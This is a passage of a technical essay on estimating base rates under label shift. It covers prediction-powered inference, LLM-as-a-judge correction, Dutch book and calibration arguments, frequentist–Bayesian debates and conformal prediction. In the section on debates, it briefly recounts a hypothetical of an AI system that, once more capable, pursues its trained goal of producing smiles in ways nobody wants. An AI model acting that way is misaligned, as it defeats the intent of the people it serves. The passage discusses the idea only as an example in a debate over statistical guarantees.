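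The two estimates come from separate data, so under label shift an operator with 125 fresh labels could average them and get a standard error of about 0.63 points. If they differ by much more than chance would explain, the label shift assumption is the first thing to doubt.

### Prediction-powered inference

The fourth option has a standard form, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed for means, quantiles and regression coefficients. For a base rate it is

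estimate = share flagged among unlabelled cases + (share positive − share flagged) among labelled cases

The first term is precise but biased, since flags are not true labels. The bracket measures the bias on the few cases that have both a flag and a true label. Suppose 125 fresh labels include 1 positive, and the classifier flags 8 of the 125. The estimate is then 5.85% + (0.8% − 6.4%), or 0.25%.

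The estimate is right on average however bad the classifier is, provided that the labelled cases are a random sample of the deployment cases and the classifier did not learn from them. With the original formula, however, poor predictions can make the estimate less precise than one that ignores the classifier, although *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) states that they merely fail to improve efficiency. In the example, the standard error is about 2.0 percentage points, more than twice that of ignoring the classifier and counting the positives in the same 125 cases. One fewer false alarm among those cases would have changed the estimate from 0.25% to 1.05%.

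*PPI++* (2023) repairs this by giving the predictions a weight λ:

estimate = share positive among labelled cases + λ × (share flagged among unlabelled − share flagged among labelled)

With a weight of 0, the method just counts labels, and with a weight of 1, it uses the original formula. With two classes and many unlabelled cases, the best weight is the chance that a flagged case is positive minus the chance that an unflagged case is positive. At a base rate of 1%, that is 15.4% − 0.1%, or about 0.15, so the method gives the classifier little weight.

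The table gives the standard error in percentage points, calculated using variance formulas from Chen and colleagues with 10,000 unlabelled cases. Every row except the first uses 500 fresh labels.

| Method | Base rate 1% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior updating with the old test set | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.33 |
| Counting the fresh positives | 0.44 | 1.34 | 2.05 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.23 |
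| The same with the best weight | 0.42 | 0.92 | 1.16 |
| Adjusted count, with sensitivity and specificity from the fresh labels | 1.18 | 1.26 | 1.40 |

At a 1% base rate, the classifier's 10,000 predictions add almost nothing to the 500 labels. At 30%, they nearly halve the standard error. The method in the last row makes the worst use of fresh labels at 1%, because it uses them to re-estimate the classifier's error rates instead of estimating the base rate directly. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than adjusted count in large samples when the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population.

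Adjusted count can still beat counting if positives are common enough. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the base rate at which the better method changes for a classifier whose sensitivity and specificity are equal. If both are 0.95, counting is better below a base rate of about 6%. If both are under about 0.85, counting is better at every base rate.

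The "best weight" row assumes that the operator knows the weight, but in practice the operator has to estimate it from the same labels. The researchers who proposed the weighting said that their intervals always improve on intervals from the labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is true only with enough labels. For normally distributed data, the weighted method beats counting if the correlation between predictions and labels exceeds 1 ÷ √(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. The running example has a correlation of 0.36 at a base rate of 1%, which would exceed this threshold with about ten labels. But flags and rare diseases are far from normally distributed, and with 125 labels the estimated weight depends on one or two positives. If the sample contains no positives, the estimated weight is zero and the method returns 0%, just as counting does.

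Mani and colleagues also found that choosing the weight and estimating the rate on the same labels tends to make intervals too narrow. To correct this, they choose the weight on one half of the labels and estimate the rate on the other, then swap the halves and average the two estimates.

### Which corrections can reuse old labels

Putting the old test set into the prediction-powered formula would save money on fresh labels, but the base rate may have changed since that set was collected. Much of the recent work on this question concerns language models as judges, where one model grades another's answers and the base rate is the share of correct answers. The labelled answers often come from an earlier collection with a different share. Lee and colleagues compare five estimators by the quantity each one needs to stay the same. Here they are on the running example, where the labels come from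 the old test set and the true rate is 1%.

| Estimator | What must stay the same | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases flagged | Nothing, but flags must equal positives in number | 5.85% |
| Old base rate | The base rate | 10% |
| Prediction-powered inference | The average gap between label and flag | 2.35% |
| Old precision, applied to the new flags | The chance that a flagged or unflagged case is positive | 5.0% |
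| Adjusted count | Sensitivity and specificity | 1.0% |

Only adjusted count remains valid when the base rate changes. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where half the answers were correct and the share correct in the labelled sample ranged from 25% to 75%. The simulation held the judge's sensitivity and specificity fixed, as the running example does, so this result was almost guaranteed. The simulation does show how the other methods behave when the label shift assumption holds exactly.

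They also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' replies. Their 95% intervals for six models' win rates contained the true rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, so a model that wins 50% of its comparisons would be hard to tell from one that wins 60%.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) compares adjusted count with a method that uses the judge's numerical score. This method fits a rising curve from score to true label on a small labelled sample, applies the curve to every case and corrects for the average error that remains. On 9,999 preference pairs from Chatbot Arena, both methods' intervals had about the right coverage, but those of adjusted count were nine times wider. The judge was weak, with sensitivity and specificity adding up to only about 1.41, so adjusted count divided by about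 0.41, which magnified every error. Adjusted count also discarded information by reducing each score to a yes or no.

When the labelled sample's class balance was changed while the target stayed at about 51%, adjusted count's bias stayed below 0.007. The curve's estimate was 0.14 too low with 30% positives in the labelled sample and 0.14 too high with 70%, so roughly 70% of the mismatch passed into the estimate. A fitted curve builds in the labelled sample's base rate, and a weak judge's scores can't move a case's estimated probability far from that rate. With no mismatch, the curve's typical error was 0.009, compared with 0.032 for adjusted count.

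The curve or prediction-powered inference suits labels from the deployment population, but adjusted count is safer for labels from an archive with a different class mix, as long as the classifier's error rate on each class has not changed.

That condition can fail even when the judge and its instructions stay the same. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had one judge grade two models' answers to biology questions. The divisor was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. When the same error rates were applied to both models in a biology comparison, the corrected result ranked the better model lower, with an interval that excluded a tie. In simulations with a divisor of 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw judgements. Fiedler concludes that an operator needs labels for each model to check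 whether sharing error rates is safe, which reduces the saving.

Some labelled samples are too small to give a usable correction. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language-model judge to estimate how often recommenders suggest items missing from a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the specificity estimate was based on 3 labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

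Crayton decided against prediction-powered inference for the prompt comparison described earlier. The second model had already labelled every target reply, and using the separately labelled replies as the correction would have again required assuming that the scorer errs equally often on both sets.

### An experiment with typed decision models

A typed decision model is a language model that returns a probability for each option the user supplies, without writing any text. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested how well such models stay calibrated when base rates change. They mainly studied Jev, a commercial model that its vendor describes as calibrated. They used five public data sets: two of requests to digital assistants and one each of financial sentiment, hate speech and question types. To create label shift, they drew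 50 sets of new class proportions and resampled the test cases to match. They chose 35 statistical tests before the main analysis.

Jev has no training set for these tasks, so EM has no old base rate to start from. Iqbal and colleagues used Jev's average score on unlabelled development cases instead, following the 2020 advice described earlier. EM lowered Jev's expected calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech, the two sets where the error was highest. The changes on the other three sets were not significant. Starting EM from the true class frequencies made calibration on those two sets worse than no correction, both for Jev and for all four other models that had no training on the task.

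Adding labels reduced calibration error far more than EM alone. On hate speech under shift, Jev's error was 27.1% with no correction, 25.4% with EM, and 7.1% with bias-corrected temperature scaling fitted on labelled cases and followed by EM.

The labelled cases in this comparison came from the development set, at the old class proportions, so the result supports keeping a labelled held-out set and using it to recalibrate before correcting the prior, but it is not evidence for fresh labels. The comparison also shows that the base rate was a minor problem for Jev. On hate speech, its calibration error was 27.9% before any shift. It gave nearly half the cases a confidence of 90% or more but was right on only 67% of those, and adjusting the base rate cannot correct that kind of overconfidence.

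Under moderate shift, Jev's calibration error grew by at most about one point more than that of a classifier trained on each task, averaged over 2,000 simulated shifts. The only significant differences were on the financial data, and the researchers had already used part of that data to check their code.

Iqbal and colleagues also measured how many labels a trained classifier needs to beat Jev outright. On hate speech, 100 to 250 were enough. One of the assistant data sets took 2,500 to 5,000, and on the other even the full 14,939 were not clearly enough. These counts exclude the development labels that the researchers used to choose among training runs, so the hate-speech figure understates the number needed. Even so, an operator with a few hundred labels and a badly calibrated general model should consider training a new classifier before refining the base-rate estimate.

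### Rare classes in production

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run for more than a year to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks a given policy. Each day, the system draws a random sample of content for a language model to label.

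The labels come from a model, so they contain errors too. Suppose 0.1% of views go to violating content, and the model catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. The measured rate is then 0.19%, nearly twice the true rate, and about half the detected violations are false. Missing a tenth of the violations lowers the estimate by at most a tenth. Pinterest therefore tunes the model's instructions mainly to reduce false positives. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the model's labels and human ones approaches the smallest change that the measurement should detect.

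The correction is harder to apply at such low base rates than it looks from the formula. An operator would need about 100,000 labelled negatives to estimate a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points, a tenth of the base rate.

Random labelling is also inefficient when positives are rare, because 500 labels at a base rate of 1% contain only about 5 positives. Pinterest's sampler is more likely to pick content with more views or a higher risk score from another model, then weights each case by the inverse of its selection probability. The weighting keeps the estimate right on average even if the risk score is poor. In production, this sampling method raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, it narrowed the interval by about 46%. Relying much more heavily on the risk score made the interval wider than not using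 the score at all, because a few cases then had very large weights.

The same method works in the running example. An operator with 500 labels could spend 200 on randomly chosen flagged cases and 300 on randomly chosen unflagged ones, then weight the two results by 5.85% and 94.15%. This lowers the standard error from 0.44 to about 0.23 percentage points. The operator uses the classifier's flags to divide the cases, but its error rates don't enter the estimate, so this method also works under any kind of shift. About 31 of the labelled cases will be positive, nearly all of them flagged. The unflagged sample will usually contain no positives, so its part of the estimate needs an exact interval.

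### When the classifier flags nothing

Many operators label only flagged cases, because a reviewer has to look at those anyway. This measures precision well, whatever has shifted. With 100 randomly chosen flagged cases, the running example's 15% precision has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. But labeling only flagged cases gives just a lower limit on the base rate, since it finds none of the positives that the classifier missed. In the running example, an operator would have to label about 940 unflagged cases to find one missed positive.

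Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) report an extreme case in *Catching One in Five*. A language-model judge was monitoring an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In a batch of 100 test conversations, the automatic gate meant to report failures flagged none. People who read all the conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects, including errors in confirming orders and tracking what was in the cart.

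With no flags, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is specificity minus 1, which is zero or negative, so the corrected rate is at most zero however many defects there are. The paper concludes that nobody can bound the true rate from such a gate without independent human review. That is right for this gate because its sensitivity to these defects was unknown and apparently close to zero, and with a sensitivity of zero every base rate fits the data. By contrast, if a classifier were known to have a sensitivity of 0.90 and never to flag a negative, no flags in 100 cases would put the base rate below about 4%.

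The gate did not trigger because the developers had set it to respond only to crashes and fixed checks. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge's written notes mentioned a suspected fault in 125. An operator could have estimated the fault rate from these notes after measuring their error rates on labelled conversations. The evidence comes from one product and from simulated customers chosen to include difficult situations, so it does not show how much such judges miss in general.

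### What fresh labels cost

Dobi and colleagues report that human labelling at Pinterest took days to weeks and allowed measurements only monthly or quarterly. Their model labels within a day at about a twentieth of the cost. Speed matters most when the base rate is moving. In the flu season described earlier, an estimate that took a month to label would be out of date.

Fresh labels also contain mistakes. Two people independently labelled 80 of the ordering agent's conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and they agreed on 8. A reviewer's false positives distort the estimated base rate just as a classifier's do. If the true rate is 1%, a reviewer who wrongly labels 1% of negatives as positive will report about 2%. Reviewers should also label without seeing the classifier's output. In the recommender study, the labelling form showed the judge's verdict, and the sample was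 too small to rule out that this influenced the reviewers.

Even when labels confirm a classifier's overall rate, it may be wrong about individual cases. In the recommender study, the judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which partly cancelled out, so the 24 errors moved the estimated rate by only 4 points.

A small audit can still catch a wrong assumption. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels for each new setting, to test whether the calibrated scores are right on average there. In their benchmark, the calibration carried over to three of four other sets of replies. It failed on the fourth, which the researchers had made deliberately unhelpful, overestimating quality by 0.31 on a 0-to-1 scale. In the earlier example where specificity fell from 0.95 to 0.93, prior updating gave a base rate of 3.3% when the truth was 1%. If 3.3% were right, 200 random labels would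 contain six or seven positives on average, and two or fewer only about 4% of the time. A sample of 50 would usually be too small to reveal the error.

An operator can also use labels to estimate the level of the base rate and unlabelled data to estimate how it has changed since. As in the earlier comparison of two weeks, flags give a better estimate of a change in the base rate than of its level. Suppose an operator counts positives among 500 random labels once a month and uses the flags on 10,000 cases each week to estimate the change since then. At a base rate of 1%, the current estimate would have a standard error of about 0.6 points, compared with 0.89 for prior updating alone. The specificity then has to stay constant only since the last labelled sample, perhaps three weeks ago, rather than since the developers built the test set.

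## What makes a claim coherent and what makes it valid

Prior updating and fresh labels both produce statements about probabilities, such as "this flagged patient has a 15% chance of being ill" or "the base rate is between 0.1% and 2.6%". Statisticians judge such statements by two standards. A person's probabilities are coherent if they obey the rules of probability and the person updates them consistently as evidence arrives. A procedure is valid if its stated error rate holds in repeated use, whatever the true value is, so a valid 95% interval contains the true value in at least 95% of repetitions.

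A claim can be coherent and wrong. An operator who still believes all of last year's test-set figures is coherent, because those figures together satisfy Bayes' rule, even if the base rate has since dropped to 1% and only 15% of flags are correct. Commenting on Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Joseph Kadane points out that someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is also coherent.

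A valid procedure can also produce a statement that is useless for the case at hand. Suppose the classifier flags 300 of 10,000 patients. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives a base rate of −2.4%, with a 95% interval from −4.1% to −0.6%. Under label shift, intervals computed this way contain the true rate in about 95% of repetitions. But this interval contains only negative values, so the operator knows that it misses the true rate.

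### The Dutch book argument

The best-known argument for coherence is about betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to Frank Ramsey and describes two theorems. If the prices at which someone will bet break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can combine bets at those prices into a Dutch book against them. If the prices obey the rules, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

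An operator can break the rules by updating only some of the probabilities. Suppose the operator accepts that the base rate is now 1%, so that 5.85% of patients are flagged and 0.9% are both ill and flagged, but still quotes the old precision of 67%. The table shows three bets on one patient, each at a price this operator considers fair, and the operator's gain or loss in dollars.

| Bet | Not flagged | Flagged, ill | Flagged, healthy |
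|---|---|---|---|
| Buy for $66.67 a ticket worth $100 if the patient is ill, with a refund if there is no flag | 0 | +33.33 | −66.67 |
| Buy for $3.90 a ticket worth $66.67 if there is a flag | −3.90 | +62.77 | +62.77 |
| Sell for $0.90 a ticket worth $100 if the patient is ill and flagged | +0.90 | −99.10 | +0.90 |
| Total | −3.00 | −3.00 | −3.00 |

An operator who uses last year's numbers throughout can't be made to lose for certain, but is still likely to lose money to a gambler who knows the true base rate. The gambler could sell that operator only the first ticket, which costs $66.67 and is worth $15.38 on average when there is a flag. The operator would then lose an average of $3.00 per patient, the same as the incoherent operator.

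The main objection is that the possibility of a sure loss doesn't show that the beliefs are irrational. Hospitals don't take bets on their patients, and anyone can refuse to bet. Alan Hájek adds that the same theorem supports a "Czech book". If someone takes the other side of each bet, the incoherent operator is certain to win $3.00. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (a 2019 post on the M-Phi blog) rejects the practice of judging beliefs by the choices they lead to.

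Many defenders reply that the bets only reveal an existing inconsistency, since the operator values the same thing at two prices. Coherence can also be defended without bets. A supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who gives a probability of 0.51 both to a statement and to its negation. The squared errors add up to 0.5002 whichever is true, while forecasts of 0.50 and 0.50 give 0.5000. Bruno de Finetti showed that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set has a lower squared error in every possible outcome. The difference in this example is tiny, and small incoherences usually add less error than a wrong base rate.

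### The version for updating

Coherence over time requires conditioning. When a flag appears, the operator's probability of illness should become the probability of illness given a flag that they held beforehand. For example, an operator who puts that probability at 15.4% before the classifier runs should not plan to move to 67% if a flag appears. David Lewis devised a betting argument for this rule.

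1. The bookmaker buys from the operator, for $15.38, a ticket worth $100 if the patient is ill, with a refund if there is no flag.
2. The bookmaker sells the operator, for $3.00, a ticket worth $51.28 if there is a flag.
3. If there is no flag, the bets end and the operator has lost $3.00.
4. If there is a flag, the bookmaker sells the operator a $100 ticket on illness for $66.67. The two $100 tickets cancel out and leave the operator $51.28 worse off. The ticket from step 2 pays that back, but it cost $3.00.

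A Dutch book strategy requires the bookmaker to know the operator's plan in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, following Bas van Fraassen, that no such strategy works against someone who departs from conditioning without having planned to. An operator who gives up the old sensitivity after learning that the hospital has bought a new scanner is therefore not open to a Dutch book. The same is true of an unplanned departure from Jeffrey's rule, on which prior correction rests.

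Gallow (2019) goes further and argues that these betting arguments for conditioning are invalid, because people who condition faithfully can also be open to a Dutch book. This can happen when the reports someone might receive overlap. Suppose flu is high in the north only, in the south only or in both, with a probability of one third each, and a newspaper will print one headline naming a region where flu is high. Conditioning on either headline raises the probability of "both" from one third to one half. The reader can foresee this rise, so a bookmaker can buy a ticket on "both" from the reader today and sell it back at a higher price tomorrow. Reports about base rates are often like this, since agencies choose what to announce.

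### Dawid's theorem

Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run, even though the forecaster may be wrong. Each day, his forecaster gives a probability of rain for the next day, having seen the outcomes of all earlier forecasts. Someone then selects days by any rule that uses only information available the day before, such as "every day with a forecast of about 30%". If the rule selects infinitely many days, the forecaster must be certain that the share of rainy days among them will converge to the average forecast.

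The proof has four steps:

1. The error on a day is the outcome, 1 or 0, minus the forecast. The forecast is the forecaster's own expected value for the outcome, so the forecaster expects an error of zero.
2. Divide the error on each selected day by the number of days selected so far, and keep a running total. In the forecaster's eyes, this total behaves like the winnings in a fair game, which mathematicians call a martingale.
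3. The variance of one error is at most 1/4, so the variance of the total is at most 1/4 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 0.41. A martingale with bounded variance converges.
4. By a standard result called Kronecker's lemma, the plain average of the errors must then go to zero.

Every probability in this proof is the forecaster's own. The theorem therefore shows only that coherent forecasters must be certain their forecasts will be calibrated, not that the forecasts will be. Suppose a forecaster names a median for each day's maximum temperature, and the actual temperature exceeds it on 80% of several hundred days. By the forecaster's own probabilities, each day had a 50% chance of exceeding its median, independent of the other days. The chance of exceeding the next median is therefore still 50%, and recalibrating in response to the record would be incoherent.

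Dawid finds it hard to accept that a coherent forecaster must assign probability zero to being miscalibrated, because forecasters often are miscalibrated and a sensible one admits it. He proposes that forecasters treat their own probabilities like a diagnostic system tuned on a training set of patients, using it while it works and changing it when there is clear evidence of miscalibration. He concedes that the change is itself incoherent and that nobody can guarantee it will help.

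Kadane defends the coherent forecaster by arguing that a complete set of beliefs would already include a response to every possible discovery, so nothing would need to change later. He admits, though, that nobody could write such beliefs down. He also points out that the theorem concerns an infinite sequence, so no finite run of bad forecasts contradicts it, and that Dawid is vague about how long a run should persuade anyone.

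The labelled stream described earlier shows why Dawid's advice matters in practice. The estimate was still 8.5% after the base rate had fallen to 1%. Under the model, the probability of seeing so few positives in the last 1,000 cases was less than one in a trillion trillion. To act on that number, an operator has to question the model itself instead of only updating within it.

Unlike Dawid's forecaster, most operators never learn the outcomes. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews the result that, without feedback, a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated on a set of exchangeable events only if the forecaster regards them as independent. Unlabelled patients are not independent, because they share an unknown base rate. The operator with a uniform prior is coherent but has no reason to expect calibration, because this operator gives each new patient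 a slightly more than 1% chance of illness while believing that the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.6%.

### Oakes's reply

Dawid left open whether some more sophisticated distribution could learn from its own calibration record and still be coherent. Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none could. Suppose the chance of rain depends on the forecast. If the forecast is 50% or less, the chance of rain is 50 points higher than the forecast, and otherwise it is 100% minus the forecast. A forecast of 30% then leads to an 80% chance of rain, and a forecast of 70% leads to a 30% chance. No forecast matches the resulting chance, so every prior is miscalibrated when the chance of rain is set this way from its own forecasts.

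Unlike the weather, fraudsters can respond to predictions. If they move to the kinds of payments that the detector scores as low-risk, the fraud rate among those payments will exceed the rate the scores predict. A prior that allows for drift will help if the drift follows the pattern the operator assumed, but it won't help against fraudsters who also adapt to the updated scores.

Two later results help in judging how much Oakes's example matters. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (Belot, 2013) builds on Mark Schervish's proof that every forecasting system is miscalibrated on uncountably many sequences, and shows that such sequences are typical in a topological sense. In the same sense, sequences of coin tosses rarely have a stable frequency of heads, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (Dawid, 1985) shows that any two forecasters who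 both stay calibrated must agree in the long run. Calibration is therefore strong evidence that the forecasts are right for the information used.

Dawid's theorem implies that coherent updating won't warn an operator when it fails under drift, and Oakes's result implies that no choice of prior removes the need for a warning. The warning has to come from outcomes, so the operator needs fresh labels and a rule, chosen in advance, for abandoning the model. Draper likewise argues in *Coherence and calibration* that all Bayesian work needs to be guided by both standards.

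### Whether classical statistics ignores base rates

Validity has also been criticized. Classical statistics, which includes hypothesis tests and confidence intervals, aims for error rates that hold whatever the truth is. Colin Howson argued in 1997 that it commits the base-rate fallacy by doing so. *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?* (Dethier 2025) reconstructs his argument with an example in which a randomly chosen person tests positive for a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. The test is wrong 5% of the time for both the ill and the healthy.

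1. Classical statistics recommends a hypothesis test to determine whether this person has the disease.
2. If so, it recommends believing that the person has the disease, since a healthy person would rarely test positive.
3. The probability that the person has the disease is about 2%.
4. Any theory that recommends believing something so improbable is unsound.

Howson concludes that classical statistics is unsound. The third premise is arithmetic, since multiplying prior odds of 1 to 999 by a likelihood ratio of 19 gives posterior odds of 19 to 999, a probability of 1.9%. Deborah Mayo, a leading philosophical defender of classical statistics, rejects the first premise. Hypothesis tests are for questions where no frequency supplies a prior, as with most scientific hypotheses. When a person is drawn at random from a population with a known base rate, classical statisticians also use Bayes' rule.

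Howson had anticipated this reply, objecting that probability theory allows any hypothesis to be a random variable, so the distinction has no basis in the mathematics. Dethier grants this but argues that the distinction can rest on what justifies a prior. Egon Pearson, who developed hypothesis testing with Jerzy Neyman, recalled that they kept to probabilities they could relate to relative frequencies because reliable figures for other priors were so rare. Ronald Fisher and modern textbooks make similar distinctions, so Dethier considers the first premise plainly false.

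Peter Achinstein's version of the argument is more careful. He argues that error rates and posterior probabilities can differ widely, that classical methods give error rates, and that posterior probabilities are what we care about. Mayo denies the last claim, because scientists also want to know how severely they have tested a hypothesis.

Dethier supports her with an argument about lotteries. You can be 99.99% sure that a ticket will lose, but you would believe the same if it were the winner, so many philosophers deny that you know it will lose. Similarly, the earlier rule that never flags anybody is 99% accurate at a base rate of 1%, but it would also clear an ill patient, as its sensitivity of zero shows. Dethier concludes that Achinstein's last premise needs a defence that nobody has given. In deployment, a doctor deciding whether to treat a flagged patient needs the posterior, and a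 buyer comparing classifiers for use at many sites needs the error rates.

Mayo also uses the example against the Bayesians. Isaac lives in a town where, according to social research, 1 student in 1,000 is ready for college. He passes an aptitude test that is wrong 5% of the time. A Bayesian who uses the town's rate as a prior gives him a 1.9% chance of being ready, compared with 0.005% if he had failed. Even a pass leaves him below 2%, so there is hardly any point in taking the test. Mayo objects that nobody drew Isaac at random from the town, so its rate is not a legitimate prior for him.

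Dethier doesn't think this settles the matter either. A strict subjectivist can give Isaac a different prior, and a committed Bayesian will reply that bad inputs produce bad outputs in any system of logic.

### Whether last year's test set supplies a prior

Classical statisticians accept a prior when a real frequency backs it. In Howson's example, the statistician knows the rate in a population, and the patient is drawn at random from it. Last year's test-set frequency of 10% is a prior of this kind for another patient drawn at random from the population the test set represents. This year's patients come from a population whose rate may differ, so their position is much like Isaac's. If the developers added extra positives to the test set, the 10% was not the rate of any real population even last year.

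A Bayesian can still use the 10% by giving it limited weight in the prior. A classical statistician would treat this year's rate as unknown and estimate it. If 5 of 500 fresh labels are positive, the exact 95% interval for the base rate runs from 0.3% to 2.3%. Applying Bayes' rule at each end, with sensitivity and specificity taken as exact, gives a precision between about 6% and 30%. This calculation uses no prior for the base rate. An estimate from unlabelled cases also rests on an observed frequency, the share of patients flagged this year, but inferring the illness rate from it depends on assuming label shift.

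### Two debates about guarantees

The same disagreement has gone on for years on LessWrong, an online forum where many members favour Bayesian reasoning. Steinhardt (2014), in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, uses "frequentist" for any method that is not Bayesian. He would rather match reality than be internally consistent, and he compares worrying about Dutch books to asking a trader whose program is about to make thousands of dollars to check that no subset of the trades loses money.

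He makes a similar point about the complete class theorem, which roughly states that for every decision rule there is a Bayesian rule that does at least as well in every possible world. The theorem doesn't identify a good rule, because many Bayesian rules are terrible, including the one followed by an operator who is certain that the base rate is 10%.

Steinhardt's main example of a better guarantee is online learning. Someone who bets on horse races after hearing many advisers can do almost as well as the best adviser, however the results come about. For penalties between 0 and 1, the standard bound on the total excess penalty is

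√(number of rounds × ln(number of advisers) ÷ 2)

Suppose an operator treats 100 possible base rates as the advisers and processes 10,000 cases. The operator's total loss exceeds that of the best single base rate by at most about 152, or 0.015 per case. This bound does not require independence, exchangeability or a prior that matches the truth. But the best single base rate is a modest standard, which Wu and colleagues also used, and the operator has to learn the true class after each case.

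Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of Bayesian reasoning, replied that Steinhardt had mistaken its purpose. He regards it as the background theory that explains why good algorithms work, whatever tradition they come from. A method that is inherently open to Dutch books must give some wrong answers, even with unlimited computing power and well-calibrated prior knowledge.

He also questioned whether any guarantee based on past performance survives a change of context. His example is an AI system that has always produced smiles by making people happy, then becomes capable enough to produce them in ways that nobody wants. Steinhardt answered that the system could have the extra option of asking its programmers, with a fixed penalty small enough to make asking worthwhile whenever it is seriously uncertain. He added that a Bayesian prior doesn't solve the problem, because it only gives such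 changes a low probability. In deployment, requesting a fresh label corresponds to asking the programmers.

The 2023 dialogue *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma* ended in partial agreement. Adrià argued that frequentism studies what real algorithms guarantee, while Bayesians insist that every belief must be a probability distribution. Daniel objected that p-values and confidence intervals give conditional probabilities in the wrong direction, and that most scientists misread them as the Bayesian quantities they want. In their joint statement, they credit frequentism with describing algorithms that people can run, and limit strict Bayesianism to cases where computation is no obstacle. Daniel still held that Bayesian reasoning is best when computation is unlimited, and Adrià disagreed.

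In one reply, Radford Neal, a statistician known for Bayesian neural networks, recommends choosing a prior, computing the posterior, checking whether the predictions make sense and starting again if they don't. He would also check performance on a validation set. Bayesian theory doesn't require this, but he considers it sensible because people make mistakes and computation has limits. A held-out set can therefore give even a committed Bayesian the check that Dawid's forecaster lacks.

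### Conformal prediction under label shift

Some methods combine the two standards by using a Bayesian model to make predictions and a labelled set to make them valid. Conformal prediction supplies the second part. It gives each case a set of classes instead of a single class, and guarantees that the set contains the true class at a stated rate. The usual version has three steps for 95% coverage:

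1. For each of the n labelled cases, compute how badly its true class fits, for example 1 minus the classifier's score for that class.
2. Sort these misfits and take the one at rank 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off.
3. For a new case, include every class whose misfit is no larger than the cut-off.

If the new case is exchangeable with the labelled ones, the misfit of its true class is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks, so it exceeds the cut-off at most 5% of the time. The sets have the stated coverage even if the classifier is uncalibrated or inaccurate, but a poor one gives large sets.

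Now suppose the running example's scores take three values, and the base rate rises from 10% to 40% in an outbreak.

| Score | Ill in test set | Healthy in test set | 95% set, unweighted | 95% set, weighted for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.92) | 60 | 5 | ill | ill |
| Middle (0.43) | 30 | 40 | healthy | ill or healthy |
| Low (0.01) | 10 | 855 | healthy | healthy |
| Coverage at 10% | | | 95.5% | |
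| Coverage at 40% | | | 83.7% | 95.7% |

The unweighted sets contain the truth for 99% of healthy patients but only 60% of ill ones, so coverage falls as illness becomes more common. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) correct for this under label shift by reweighting the labelled cases to the new base rate, as described earlier for performance metrics. Each ill patient in the test set then counts as 4 and each healthy one as 0.67. The old cut-off covers only 83.7% of the total weight, so the operator has to raise it until the sets for middle scores include "ill".

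The 95% is an average over patients. After weighting, the set "healthy" is right for 93% of patients with low scores, and the set "ill" is right for 99% of those with high scores. A doctor who wants the probability for one patient still needs prior correction.

An operator can also avoid estimating the base rate by choosing a separate cut-off for each class. According to *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026), this gives the stated coverage within each class as long as the cases in that class are exchangeable. Under label shift, they are exchangeable at any base rate. However, the prediction sets can become uninformative. In the example, 10% of ill patients have low scores, so reaching 95% coverage for the ill means including "ill" in every patient's set. The low and middle scorers, 935 of the 1,000 test patients, would all get "ill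 or healthy".

*Conformal Bayes under Label Shift* tests the combination with a Bayesian model that predicts a number instead of a class. It measures the misfit of a value as the negative logarithm of the probability density that the model gives it. Its simulations, averaged over 300 runs, shifted the outcomes towards higher values by increasing amounts. Under the strongest shift, coverage of the unweighted 90% intervals fell to 83.9% with 5 input features and 2,000 training cases, and to 88.3% with 50 features and 50 training cases. Coverage of the weighted intervals stayed at 90% in both settings, whichever version of the Bayesian model supplied the misfits.

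The Bayesian part therefore affected only the width of the intervals. When training data were plentiful, applying prior correction to the model's predictions gave the narrowest intervals. When data were scarce, that correction overshot and gave an average width of 11.5, compared with 6.6 for a method that adjusts the model's parameters instead. Weighting the cut-off and leaving the model unchanged also did almost as well as adjusting the parameters in that case.

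These simulations used the true size of the shift, which an operator would have to estimate. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) notes that finite-sample guarantees usually assume the true weights are known, and that guarantees based on estimated weights generally hold only as the data grow without limit. In the table's example, an operator who estimates 40% when the true rate is 70% gets 92.8% coverage instead of 95%.

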